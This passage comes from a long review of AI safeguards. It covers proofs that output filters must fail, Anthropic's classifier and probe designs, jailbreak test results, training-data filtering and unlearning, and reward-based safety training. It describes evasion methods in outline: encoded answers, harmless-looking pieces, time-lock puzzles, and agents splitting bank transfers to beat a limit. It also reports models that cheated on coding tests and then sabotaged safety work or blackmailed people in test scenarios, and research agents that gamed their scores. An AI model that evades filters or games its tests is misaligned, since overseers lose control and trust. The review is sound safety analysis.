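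Amer and colleagues prove a similar result about an output's effect on its reader, but only for an idealised reader who carries out every instruction exactly and has unlimited time and memory. They point out that this is not a theorem about persuasion, so it doesn't prove that a filter must fail to recognise text that would deepen someone's delusion.

Amer and colleagues stress that the theorem also has no bearing on how often a filter goes wrong in ordinary use. It ignores how likely each text is, and a filter that misjudges infinitely many texts can still have an error rate of one in a billion. They show that for any policy and any error rate above zero, there is a guard that blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks permitted outputs less often than that. The guard passes only the permitted texts on a very long but finite list, which covers nearly everything the model is likely to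 produce. For an undecidable policy, no general method can construct such guards, so the result shows only that good ones exist. Real chatbots also stop at a length limit, so they can produce only finitely many texts. In principle a table could hold the right verdict for each one, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them.

Average error matters less when someone is looking for the rare mistakes. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound of ασλ on the expected loss per use, where α is the chance that the user is an attacker, σ is the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and λ is the smallest loss that follows. If, to take an invented example, one use in 100,000 is an attack, one attack in ten succeeds, and each success costs at least $50 million, the expected loss is at least $50 per use, even if the guard almost never errs with anyone else. The most informative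 tests for misuse are therefore those in which skilled people try to break the filter.

### Disguises, harmless pieces and slow puzzles

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues had earlier proved an impossibility result in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that does cover outputs of limited length. They assume that a model can rewrite its answer in any code the user describes, and that the filter doesn't know which codes the user can read. Any innocent-looking text could then be an encoded version of a forbidden one. A filter that has to stop encoded versions too must either block everything or allow everything.

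Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real models don't fully meet the first assumption, because models make mistakes when they follow complicated instructions. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic measured this effect by testing Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, while using two jailbreaks that break up the request and disguise the answer. The model's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one jailbreak and to 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past the filter this way therefore gets noticeably worse help. But the gap between the two jailbreaks suggests that better disguises are possible, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find them.

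An attacker can also avoid asking for anything forbidden. Glukhov and colleagues use the example of ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Its parts include functions with ordinary uses, and an attacker could request each one in a separate conversation and assemble them later. A filter that judged each output correctly would still miss the attack. The attacker has to know how the parts fit together, but the model may supply that too.

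Glukhov and colleagues conclude that companies should treat this as a computer security problem and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring. A company could also restrict its chatbot to pre-approved answers, but that would remove most of the reason to use a language model.

Even where a perfect filter exists, it may be too slow to use. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows this with time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a fairly large, predictable amount of computation to solve. In the proof, an attacker hides a harmful instruction in such a puzzle inside an ordinary-looking prompt. The model runs long enough to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. If the puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, a filter that runs much faster than the model can't solve the puzzle or distinguish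 the prompt from an innocent one. This difference in speed is realistic because companies want filters that are cheap to run.

However, the proof constructs a special model that behaves this way. It doesn't show that Claude or ChatGPT would. Ball and colleagues admit that their model is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have turned into real ones before. In 2016, for example, an attacker stole over $60 million by using a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that had looked like a theoretical oddity. Ball and colleagues also prove a related result for output filters, including filters that run for longer than the model, but they choose both the model and the definition of harm to suit that proof.

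Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, which is right if "safe" means guaranteed safe. A company can still measure how well an imperfect filter works, or build one that reads the model's internal activity, and Anthropic has done both.

### Judging the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the first version of Anthropic's system. One classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the answer as the model wrote it. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules that allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with the synthesis of chemical weapons. In tests summarised in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against an unguarded model and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers in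 place. Participants in a public contest to break the system found one universal jailbreak.

Later testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a request among harmless material so that the input classifier missed it, or have the model use code words so that the answer looked harmless to the output classifier. Both attacks worked because neither classifier saw the whole conversation. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which first checks the prompt and then repeatedly checks the prompt and the growing answer together. An answer full of code words looks much more suspicious when the classifier can also see the prompt that defined them.

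This classifier cost 50% more to run than the older pair. To save money, the researchers had a cheaper classifier screen every exchange and send suspicious ones to a more accurate, expensive one. Because the cheaper classifier doesn't block anything itself, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

In the final version, a linear probe replaces the lightweight classifier. The probe computes a weighted sum of the model's own activations at each token, much like the detector that Zhang and colleagues trained. This adds almost no computation because the model has already produced the activations. For a model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model.

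Training a probe is awkward because a harmful answer often has a harmless beginning, while the training label covers the whole exchange. A probe trained to label every token of such an answer harmful would learn to flag harmless openings. The researchers avoided this by averaging the probe's harm scores over 16 tokens at a time and giving most weight to the highest scores. The probe can therefore detect harm well into an answer, where ordinary refusal training has least effect.

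The finished system works in this order:

1. The probe scores every exchange while the model is writing.
2. It sends the most suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5.
3. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier.
4. If the combined score is too high, it refuses.

Some evidence suggests that these two layers make different mistakes. On a collection of jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less closely with the Haiku classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than either did alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for this comparison on the same data they used to test it, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

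Anthropic tested each complete system by inviting people to find a jailbreak that would extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it extracted answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and as "universal" if it did so for all eight. The table shows Cunningham and colleagues' results. The first row is a rebuilt version of the original system, and costs are relative to that version.

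| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Universal attacks | Computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

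The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. The single high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

### What the ratios compare

Cunningham and colleagues say that the final system cuts computation by a factor of 40, but that is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most computation of any design in the table. The reduction is about 29-fold relative to the rebuilt original and about eightfold relative to the two-stage classifiers. Anthropic also says that the first version of the filters added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model, and that the new version adds roughly 1%. The 1% is an estimate for Claude Opus 4, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.

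Only part of the reported drop in refusals comes from the new design. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% of traffic for the first version to 0.05% for the new one. But a rebuilt version of the original design refused only 0.073%, so the new design itself lowered refusals by about a third. The rest of the drop presumably came from other changes, such as newer training or different thresholds. The final system also refuses slightly more than either of the intermediate designs, a tradeoff for using less compute and resisting attacks better.

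The testers found so few vulnerabilities that it is uncertain how much better the final system resists attack than the rebuilt original. If the final system were just as weak, they would have found about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the testers would still have had about a one-in-nine chance of finding one or none. The two systems also guarded different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little.

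The failure to find a universal attack is encouraging, but one may still exist. Contest participants also found none against the two-stage classifiers, but expert testers outside the contest did, using automated tools and considerable effort. A contest measures only what its participants can do in the time they are willing to spend, and a government or a determined criminal group may spend more.

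### The cost of blocking harmless requests

A refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals in a million requests, compared with 3,800 at the first version's reported rate of 0.38%. The probe would send about 55,000 of the million requests to the second classifier, and nearly all of those users would get their answers as usual.

In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025, the filter flagged 0.05% of requests, or 500 in every million. That is how Cunningham and colleagues define the figure, whereas Anthropic's summary describes the whole 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries. Most of the 500 are probably harmless. The true number of attempts to get help with a weapon is unknown, but if there were 20 in a million requests and the filter caught them all, the other 480 refusals, or 96%, would be mistakes.

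These mistakes affect some users more than others. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A biology student might regularly run into a filter that someone asking for recipes may never encounter. An average over all traffic hides this difference because most people don't ask about biology.

Part of the problem is that many filters judge only the request. *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) points out that a model often handles a dangerous-sounding request safely, by refusing, giving a warning or explaining the law. An input filter blocks the request anyway, along with innocent ones that merely sound alarming. Li and Zhan instead use the model's activations to predict whether its answer will be harmful. On research models that handle both text and images, they report far fewer unnecessary refusals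 with similar protection. The approach relies on the model's own training to handle the requests the filter no longer blocks.

Sometimes a company deliberately accepts more false alarms from its filters. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it set Fable's cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests it knew were probably benign, with a larger "safety margin" than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifiers then reaches only requests within this margin, which are unlikely to do harm.

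Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable's classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk activities that security professionals do legitimately, such as breaking into a client's network to test it. They also block a large fraction of low-risk requests, such as looking for software flaws that other models can already find. They should allow benign tasks such as debugging, but sometimes block those too.

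Soon after Fable's release, Amazon researchers found a way to get it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic responded with a new classifier that blocks this technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer.

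Blocking can also make people less safe. Amer and colleagues argue that a filter may withhold the information someone needs to recognise a danger or fix it. For example, a security engineer may have to find flaws to repair them. A low refusal rate isn't enough to show whether a filter does more good than harm, because that also depends on which answers it withholds.

### What outside testers have found

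Most of the evidence above comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tests many companies' safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. The forbidden answers these jailbreaks extracted were almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

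AISI also found that some systems had become much harder to break. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak to one system. The other required a new jailbreak and took over seven hours, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

Seven hours isn't much for a well-funded attacker, and the work may only need to be done once. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse or share it until the company notices and blocks it. How much it helps to make jailbreaks harder to find therefore depends partly on how quickly the company finds and fixes new ones. Some companies now put more effort into this, and AISI counts it among the reasons for the improvement.

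The 40-fold figure also comes from biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects. AISI usually found jailbreaks much more easily for requests on other subjects, and simple, widely known techniques still worked on some systems. A few malicious requests needed no jailbreak. More capable models weren't reliably better protected. In data from a public contest, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much work a company puts into them.

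Filters offer hardly any protection for open models. Anyone who runs one on their own computer can leave the filters out, and the developer can't fix a weakness in copies that people have already downloaded.

AISI still sees value in imperfect safeguards, because strong ones on the most capable models can delay the point at which dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available, giving governments and others time to prepare. It also cautions that a successful jailbreak isn't necessarily dangerous, since the answer may be wrong or useless to a novice.

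Tests of newer models also show a mixture of progress and failure. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked. The six hours can't be compared directly with the earlier seven, because this test covered hacking and the earlier one covered biology.

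*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a June 2026 test by the AI Security Lab at the research institute AI4I. The lab tried four families of automated jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Both models resisted most attacks. According to the lab's summary, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), fixed disguises almost never worked, and most successes came from attacks that adjust after each failed attempt. The results reflect the models' training as well as any filters, but they suggest that a list of known jailbreaks is a poor test of a current system.

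At the end of that June, Anthropic said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but that making any model fully immune is probably impossible. People don't always agree on what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker claimed to have broken Fable shortly after its release, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. The company made a similar point about the Amazon researchers' discovery. Every other model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit.

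To settle such disputes, Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what attackers can already do gets the lowest overall rating. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell, a serious software flaw, would have rated highly in December 2021, when the flaw was new, but would rate zero today because every scanner detects it.

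This is a sensible way to think about harm, and better than counting jailbreaks. But it lets companies play down failures of their own safeguards, so it would be more convincing if outsiders did the scoring. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did test Fable's old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says the testers agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong.

Outside testing can also lead to broader fixes than a patch. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a universal jailbreak that government testers built by encoding harmful exchanges to escape detection. Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards instead of only blocking that attack. By the transfer test, this is better than a patch, but it fixes only the filter.

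Nearly all of these tests concern misuse, so they give little idea of how often filters miss self-harm content.

### Attempted and completed violations

A filter doesn't change the model, so the model may keep trying to do what the filter blocks. Yu, Carroll and Bentley measured this with a simulated bank in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026). They gave two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, a tool for transferring money. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger payment to get around it. In some runs the software blocked forbidden transfers, and in others it recorded them but let them through.

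When the task required some arithmetic first, Llama attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of runs with blocking and completed violations in 41% of runs without it. These are separate sets of runs, so the difference between the figures doesn't measure the share of violations that the software stopped. But counting only completed violations can mislead, because a bank using the blocking software would see no transfers above the limit even though the model kept attempting them.

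The same models broke the policy less when they could only reply in text. Llama never gave advice that broke it, and Mistral gave such advice in at most 18% of cases in any category. In one example, a model without the tool refused to transfer $2,000 because the amount exceeded the limit. With the tool and no blocking, it made two transfers of $1,000. Some difference is inevitable, since a model that can't transfer money can't make a forbidden transfer. Yu and colleagues treat the attempts as evidence of intent, which is a bit strong, because a model that misunderstood a complicated instruction could make the same attempts. Whatever the explanation, blocking the attempts didn't remove the models' tendency to make them.

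The two bank rules also differ in how well software can enforce them. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can be exact if the harmful actions are clearly specified and the monitor sees every action and can stop it. The $1,000 limit meets these conditions because the software only has to check one number. Splitting is harder to catch because each $1,000 transfer is allowed by itself, and whether two transfers make up one payment depends on their purpose. Similarly, the harm in separately requested pieces of ransomware depends on what someone plans to build.

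The software can therefore enforce the limit perfectly while the model still gets round it in a way that looks permitted. Blocked attempts are useful evidence that the model tends to try to get round the limit, provided someone records them. An operator who looked only at the account balances would have no reason to retrain the model.

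## Can harmful behaviour be prevented during training instead?

Software that blocks a forbidden bank transfer leaves the model just as likely to attempt it. Better training might remove that tendency, or the knowledge that makes a harmful answer possible. Filtering a dangerous subject out of the training text seems to come closest to fixing the cause, at least in models far smaller than commercial ones, but it also removes knowledge that people need for good purposes. Rewarding safe answers and fixing flawed training tasks have both improved models' behaviour, but some of the bad behaviour can return in situations that the training or tests didn't cover.

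### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build models that had never learned the biology most relevant to weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, using the full collection for one model and filtered versions for the others.

The filter starts with a list of suspicious terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 documents on risky biology. It keeps any document with fewer than two of these terms, which covers over 90% of the collection. A small classifier can then check the rest and restore the harmless ones. The word search takes little computation, and the classifier needed less than 1% of the computation used for training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the list caught, or 8 to 9% of the total.

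The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to bioweapons but fairly harmless in themselves. A model can score 46% without knowing the subject by always picking the longest of the four answers, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. On this version, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing. The researchers saw no loss of general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

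This is a good result on the removal test, because the models couldn't answer even though they had no refusal training or output filter to remove.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed, using 10,000 training steps on 305 million tokens of biology text. The filtered models withstood the attack more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Other researchers have typically undone such safeguards within a few hundred steps. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect obtaining the text to be the main obstacle. The makers of the WMDP tests spent over $200,000 on their questions and data, and material on real weapons would be harder to obtain.

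### How long the ignorance lasts

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. A news report about a war may include two sentences on a disease, and a token filter can hide those and keep the rest. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models they trained were too small to do anything dangerous. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging because the most dangerous models are large.

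Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found a way to strengthen document filtering, but their results also make filtering alone look much weaker. They removed medical documents from the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. Finally, they counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to match an unfiltered one.

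The table gives their results for models with about one billion parameters. Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text or a correct answer, so a positive number means the model did worse than an unfiltered one.

| Method | Change in general loss | Change in loss on biology questions | Tokens needed to recover (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | −0.02 | +0.44 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | +0.06 | +1.01 | 0.23 |
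| Document filtering, then unlearning | +0.06 | +1.13 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with suppression | +0.01 | +0.59 | 2.09 |

Undoing suppression during training would take an attacker about 2 million tokens, roughly 20 times as many as undoing document filtering alone, which would take 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. Suppression also harmed the model's performance in biology less than token filtering or unlearning did. The protection is still thin, because 2 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's training data.

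That result seems to conflict with the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two experiments measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could answer specific questions. Glarou and Jaggi tested whether it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same small size, which a model might do mostly by learning the vocabulary and style of such papers. Answering questions is closer to what an attacker wants, so the more hopeful result in *Deep Ignorance* is probably more relevant. But neither experiment used a model anywhere near as capable as a commercial chatbot.

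### Removing knowledge afterwards

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so developers want to remove knowledge from a finished one. Methods for doing this are called unlearning. One of the best known, RMU, trains the model further so that unwanted text produces something like random noise in its activations, while other text produces the same activations as before.

Unlearning can be easier to reverse than filtering. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the model treated with RMU, an unlearning method, started out much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, but it recovered almost at once when trained on medical papers. At the largest size, it needed only a thirteenth as many tokens to recover as the model trained with token filtering.

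O'Brien and colleagues found the same weakness in circuit breaking, a related method that diverts a model's activations when it processes harmful text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, with no special biology in them, quickly brought the knowledge back. The filtered models learned nothing dangerous from the same articles. Circuit breaking therefore fails the removal test much as refusal training does, because the knowledge is still in the model and later training can accidentally make it accessible again.

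Yet circuit breaking stopped one attack that filtering couldn't. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and let the models read the relevant abstract before answering. The filtered models did well because they could still understand unfamiliar text, while the models with circuit breaking mostly couldn't use the abstract. None of the defences worked when the researchers trained the models further and also gave them the abstracts.

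O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who already has the right paper may not need a chatbot to read it. But a novice may need help finding and understanding the paper, and a chatbot with web search can help with both. A company that filters a model's training text could therefore undo part of the benefit by adding a search tool.

### What else the filter removes

Rathi and Radford used filtering to remove medical knowledge from models, as a stand-in for harmful knowledge. When asked everyday health questions, one filtered model said that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. This counted as success because medicine was a stand-in, but a chatbot that had lost virology or network security would presumably give equally bad answers to vaccine researchers and system administrators.

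The damage also spreads to related subjects. Every method in Glarou and Jaggi's table, including plain document filtering, made the model worse at biology. Rathi and Radford also saw a slight loss in biology, but none in other sciences or the humanities.

A model that knows little about a subject is also harder to control within that subject. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model trained with token filtering refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more of the others. Apparently it only had to distinguish unfamiliar subjects from familiar ones. But filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would find it difficult to allow questions about one and refuse questions about the other.

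O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It seems poorly suited to hacking, because much of hacking relies on ordinary programming skills. As a compromise, the researchers suggest that companies that keep their models private leave dual-use knowledge out of the model, store it in a database, and give only trusted users' chatbots access. This is sensible, but its safety depends on the access controls, which are another kind of guardrail.

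Filtering training data has worked less well against bad tendencies than against dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier projects that filtered out toxic and other harmful text. After safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. A model may have to learn what abuse looks like to avoid it. Filtering is also a poor fit for problems such as a chatbot flattering people or encouraging them to depend on it, because there is no small set of documents to remove.

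It is difficult to know how much companies filter harmful content from their training text. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned doing so, but none explained precisely what they removed or how well it worked. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data from one new model's training text, and leaves filters for individual harms to future work. Developers may also hesitate to discard text. Mohri and Duchi (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that large models trained with enough computation benefit even from text that developers usually reject as low-quality. They studied filters for quality, so this is only weak evidence about filters for harmful content, but it suggests that filtering could reduce general ability more in larger models.

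### Rewarding safe answers

In 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which tries to improve how a model uses what it knows by teaching it to reason about a written safety policy before answering. OpenAI gives a reasoning model a request together with the relevant policy, and the model writes out its reasoning and an answer. Another model discards the unsafe examples. OpenAI then removes the policy text from the remaining requests and trains the model on these examples, so that it learns to recall and apply the policy by itself. It then trains the model further with reinforcement learning. OpenAI used this method for its o1 and o3 models.

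The model still had to either comply or refuse, and its choice often depended on the wording of the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example involving pyrogen, a material used in fireworks. o3 supplied detailed specifications when asked in dry technical language for the battery, wiring and current needed to ignite it from 25 metres away. It refused when asked how to "light a pyrogen at a distance", although the request included the same details.

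Safe completions, the method OpenAI used for GPT-5, shift attention from the request to the answer. During reinforcement learning, one score between 0 and 1 measures how well an answer follows the safety policy (*s*), and another measures how helpful it is (*h*). The reward is their product:

$$r = h \times s$$

In an example with invented scores, a full set of ignition instructions gets 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal gets 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that withholds the numbers but explains the fire regulations and recommends a certified firing system gets 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model towards the most useful answer that the policy allows.

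Under this formula, an answer that breaks the policy can still earn a higher reward than one that follows it. If a mildly unsafe answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety, its reward is 0.45, which is higher than that of a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.4. This may be why one of OpenAI's experimental models did slightly worse than its refusal-trained counterpart on openly malicious requests about wrongdoing. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably less severe.

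They compared two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. The two models in the experimental pair differed only in their type of safety training. The one trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others. In the other pair, GPT-5 scored higher on safety than the older o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but those two models also differed in many ways besides safety training.

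Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy broadly agreed. They rated 90% of the experimental safe-completion model's answers safe, slightly more than the 87% for its twin. The difference in helpfulness was larger. Reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and its twin in 30%, with the rest tied. When GPT-5 gave an unsafe answer to a question about biological risks, graders rated the harm moderate or high 14.7% of the time, compared with 42.7% for o3.

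Some of the reported gain in helpfulness comes from how it is scored. Yuan and colleagues' automatic grader gives a bare refusal the lowest mark, 1 out of 4, and safety education at least 2. A model that adds advice to its refusals will therefore score better on malicious prompts even if nobody wanted the advice. All the results also come from OpenAI itself.

Even so, safe-completion training goes further than teaching a model a stock apology, because the training scores the content of the whole answer. It also transfers to some extent, since it helped with requests that hide their purpose. It does much worse on the removal test, because the model keeps the dangerous knowledge and has only learned not to share it. The experiments don't show how well the training withstands attempts to undo it.

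The compliance test could also miss some harmful conversations. Its graders looked for illicit, erotic and hateful content and for sensitive personal information, but a chatbot that tells a man he has discovered a threat to the internet may produce none of these.

### When the training task teaches the wrong thing

Some harmful behaviour comes from flaws in training. Developers teach models to program by rewarding code that passes automatic tests, but a model can get the reward without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it can write code that ends the program before the tests run.

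*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) showed that bad behaviour learned in training can spread to other tasks. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious users, although nobody had rewarded them for doing so. Safety training on chat prompts made the models' behaviour look better in chat, but the misbehaviour remained in agent tasks, where a model acts through tools.

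The most reliable remedy the Anthropic team tested was inoculation prompting, which involves telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this exercise. The model still cheated, but it didn't develop the wider misbehaviour. A likely explanation is that a well-behaved assistant could also cheat when given permission, so learning to do it doesn't push the model towards worse behaviour in general.

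Jose and Stastny reproduced both findings with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time. They then put the models in scenarios where a model could blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system, or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. The cheating models behaved worse overall. Those trained with the permissive instruction scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. But in a separate replication, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the instruction in the models they tested.

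Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the same message in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking and defended this view in debates. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never read the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.36. This illustrates the problem that critics of guardrails describe, because the model gave the desired answers to every kind of question about its beliefs, yet those answers were a poor guide to how it would behave after further training.

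Inoculation prompting can itself hide a problem. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained models on bad examples and tested several ways of preventing wider misbehaviour. In one experiment, they mixed deliberately insecure computer code with ordinary helpful chat. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time. When it was prompted to format its answers as Python code, the rate rose to 25%. Training a model on 10,000 good chat examples after the insecure code didn't remove the effect either.

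Models trained with an inoculation prompt also passed the standard tests. But prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt, including some with the opposite meaning, could bring the misbehaviour back. The effect was weaker when models trained on their own answers or on examples with reasoning, which is closer to how Anthropic uses the technique. Dubiński and colleagues still consider these methods worthwhile because they reduce misbehaviour overall. The transfer test shows that they don't remove it completely, though a developer who tested only with ordinary chat questions would think they had.

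Fixing the programming tests is more direct. When Jose and Stastny closed the loopholes, the models couldn't learn to cheat and didn't become more misaligned. But developers can close only the loopholes they know about.

### Letting AI look for the repairs

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for better training methods. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks, sycophancy and the disclosure of private information. In each attempt, an agent proposed a method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour, and received the model's scores on three to five safety benchmarks. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

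The experiment includes a version of the transfer test, in which the researchers hid one benchmark for each problem from the agents. The top method improved on the original model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly to simulated conversations. When the agents worked towards a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, which suggests that a developer who trains against one known failure will often fix only that failure.

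In two runs on sycophancy, the agents' repairs closed only 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. The agents did take only about six hours on average to beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, but each researcher had one try and the agents made roughly 150.

A more ambitious test used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of Anthropic's safety training. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, spent about 60 hours designing training data for the early version. The best resulting model was trained on only about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on a simulated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. If that holds up, many known faults may take little effort to reduce, and companies would have less excuse for relying on filters alone.

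Monitors also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis and colleagues, warns that automated work could contain serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice, because much alignment research involves vague questions with answers that are hard to check. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing problems with existing benchmarks. They accept that their results may not extend to failures nobody can yet measure, and they didn't test whether the gains survive long further training on other tasks.

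### The same model in another product

Better training can reduce tendencies, such as agreeing too readily, that do harm in many products. But none of these experiments changed the product around the model, including how much a chatbot remembers about a user, what persona it has, or whether the company wants people to keep talking.

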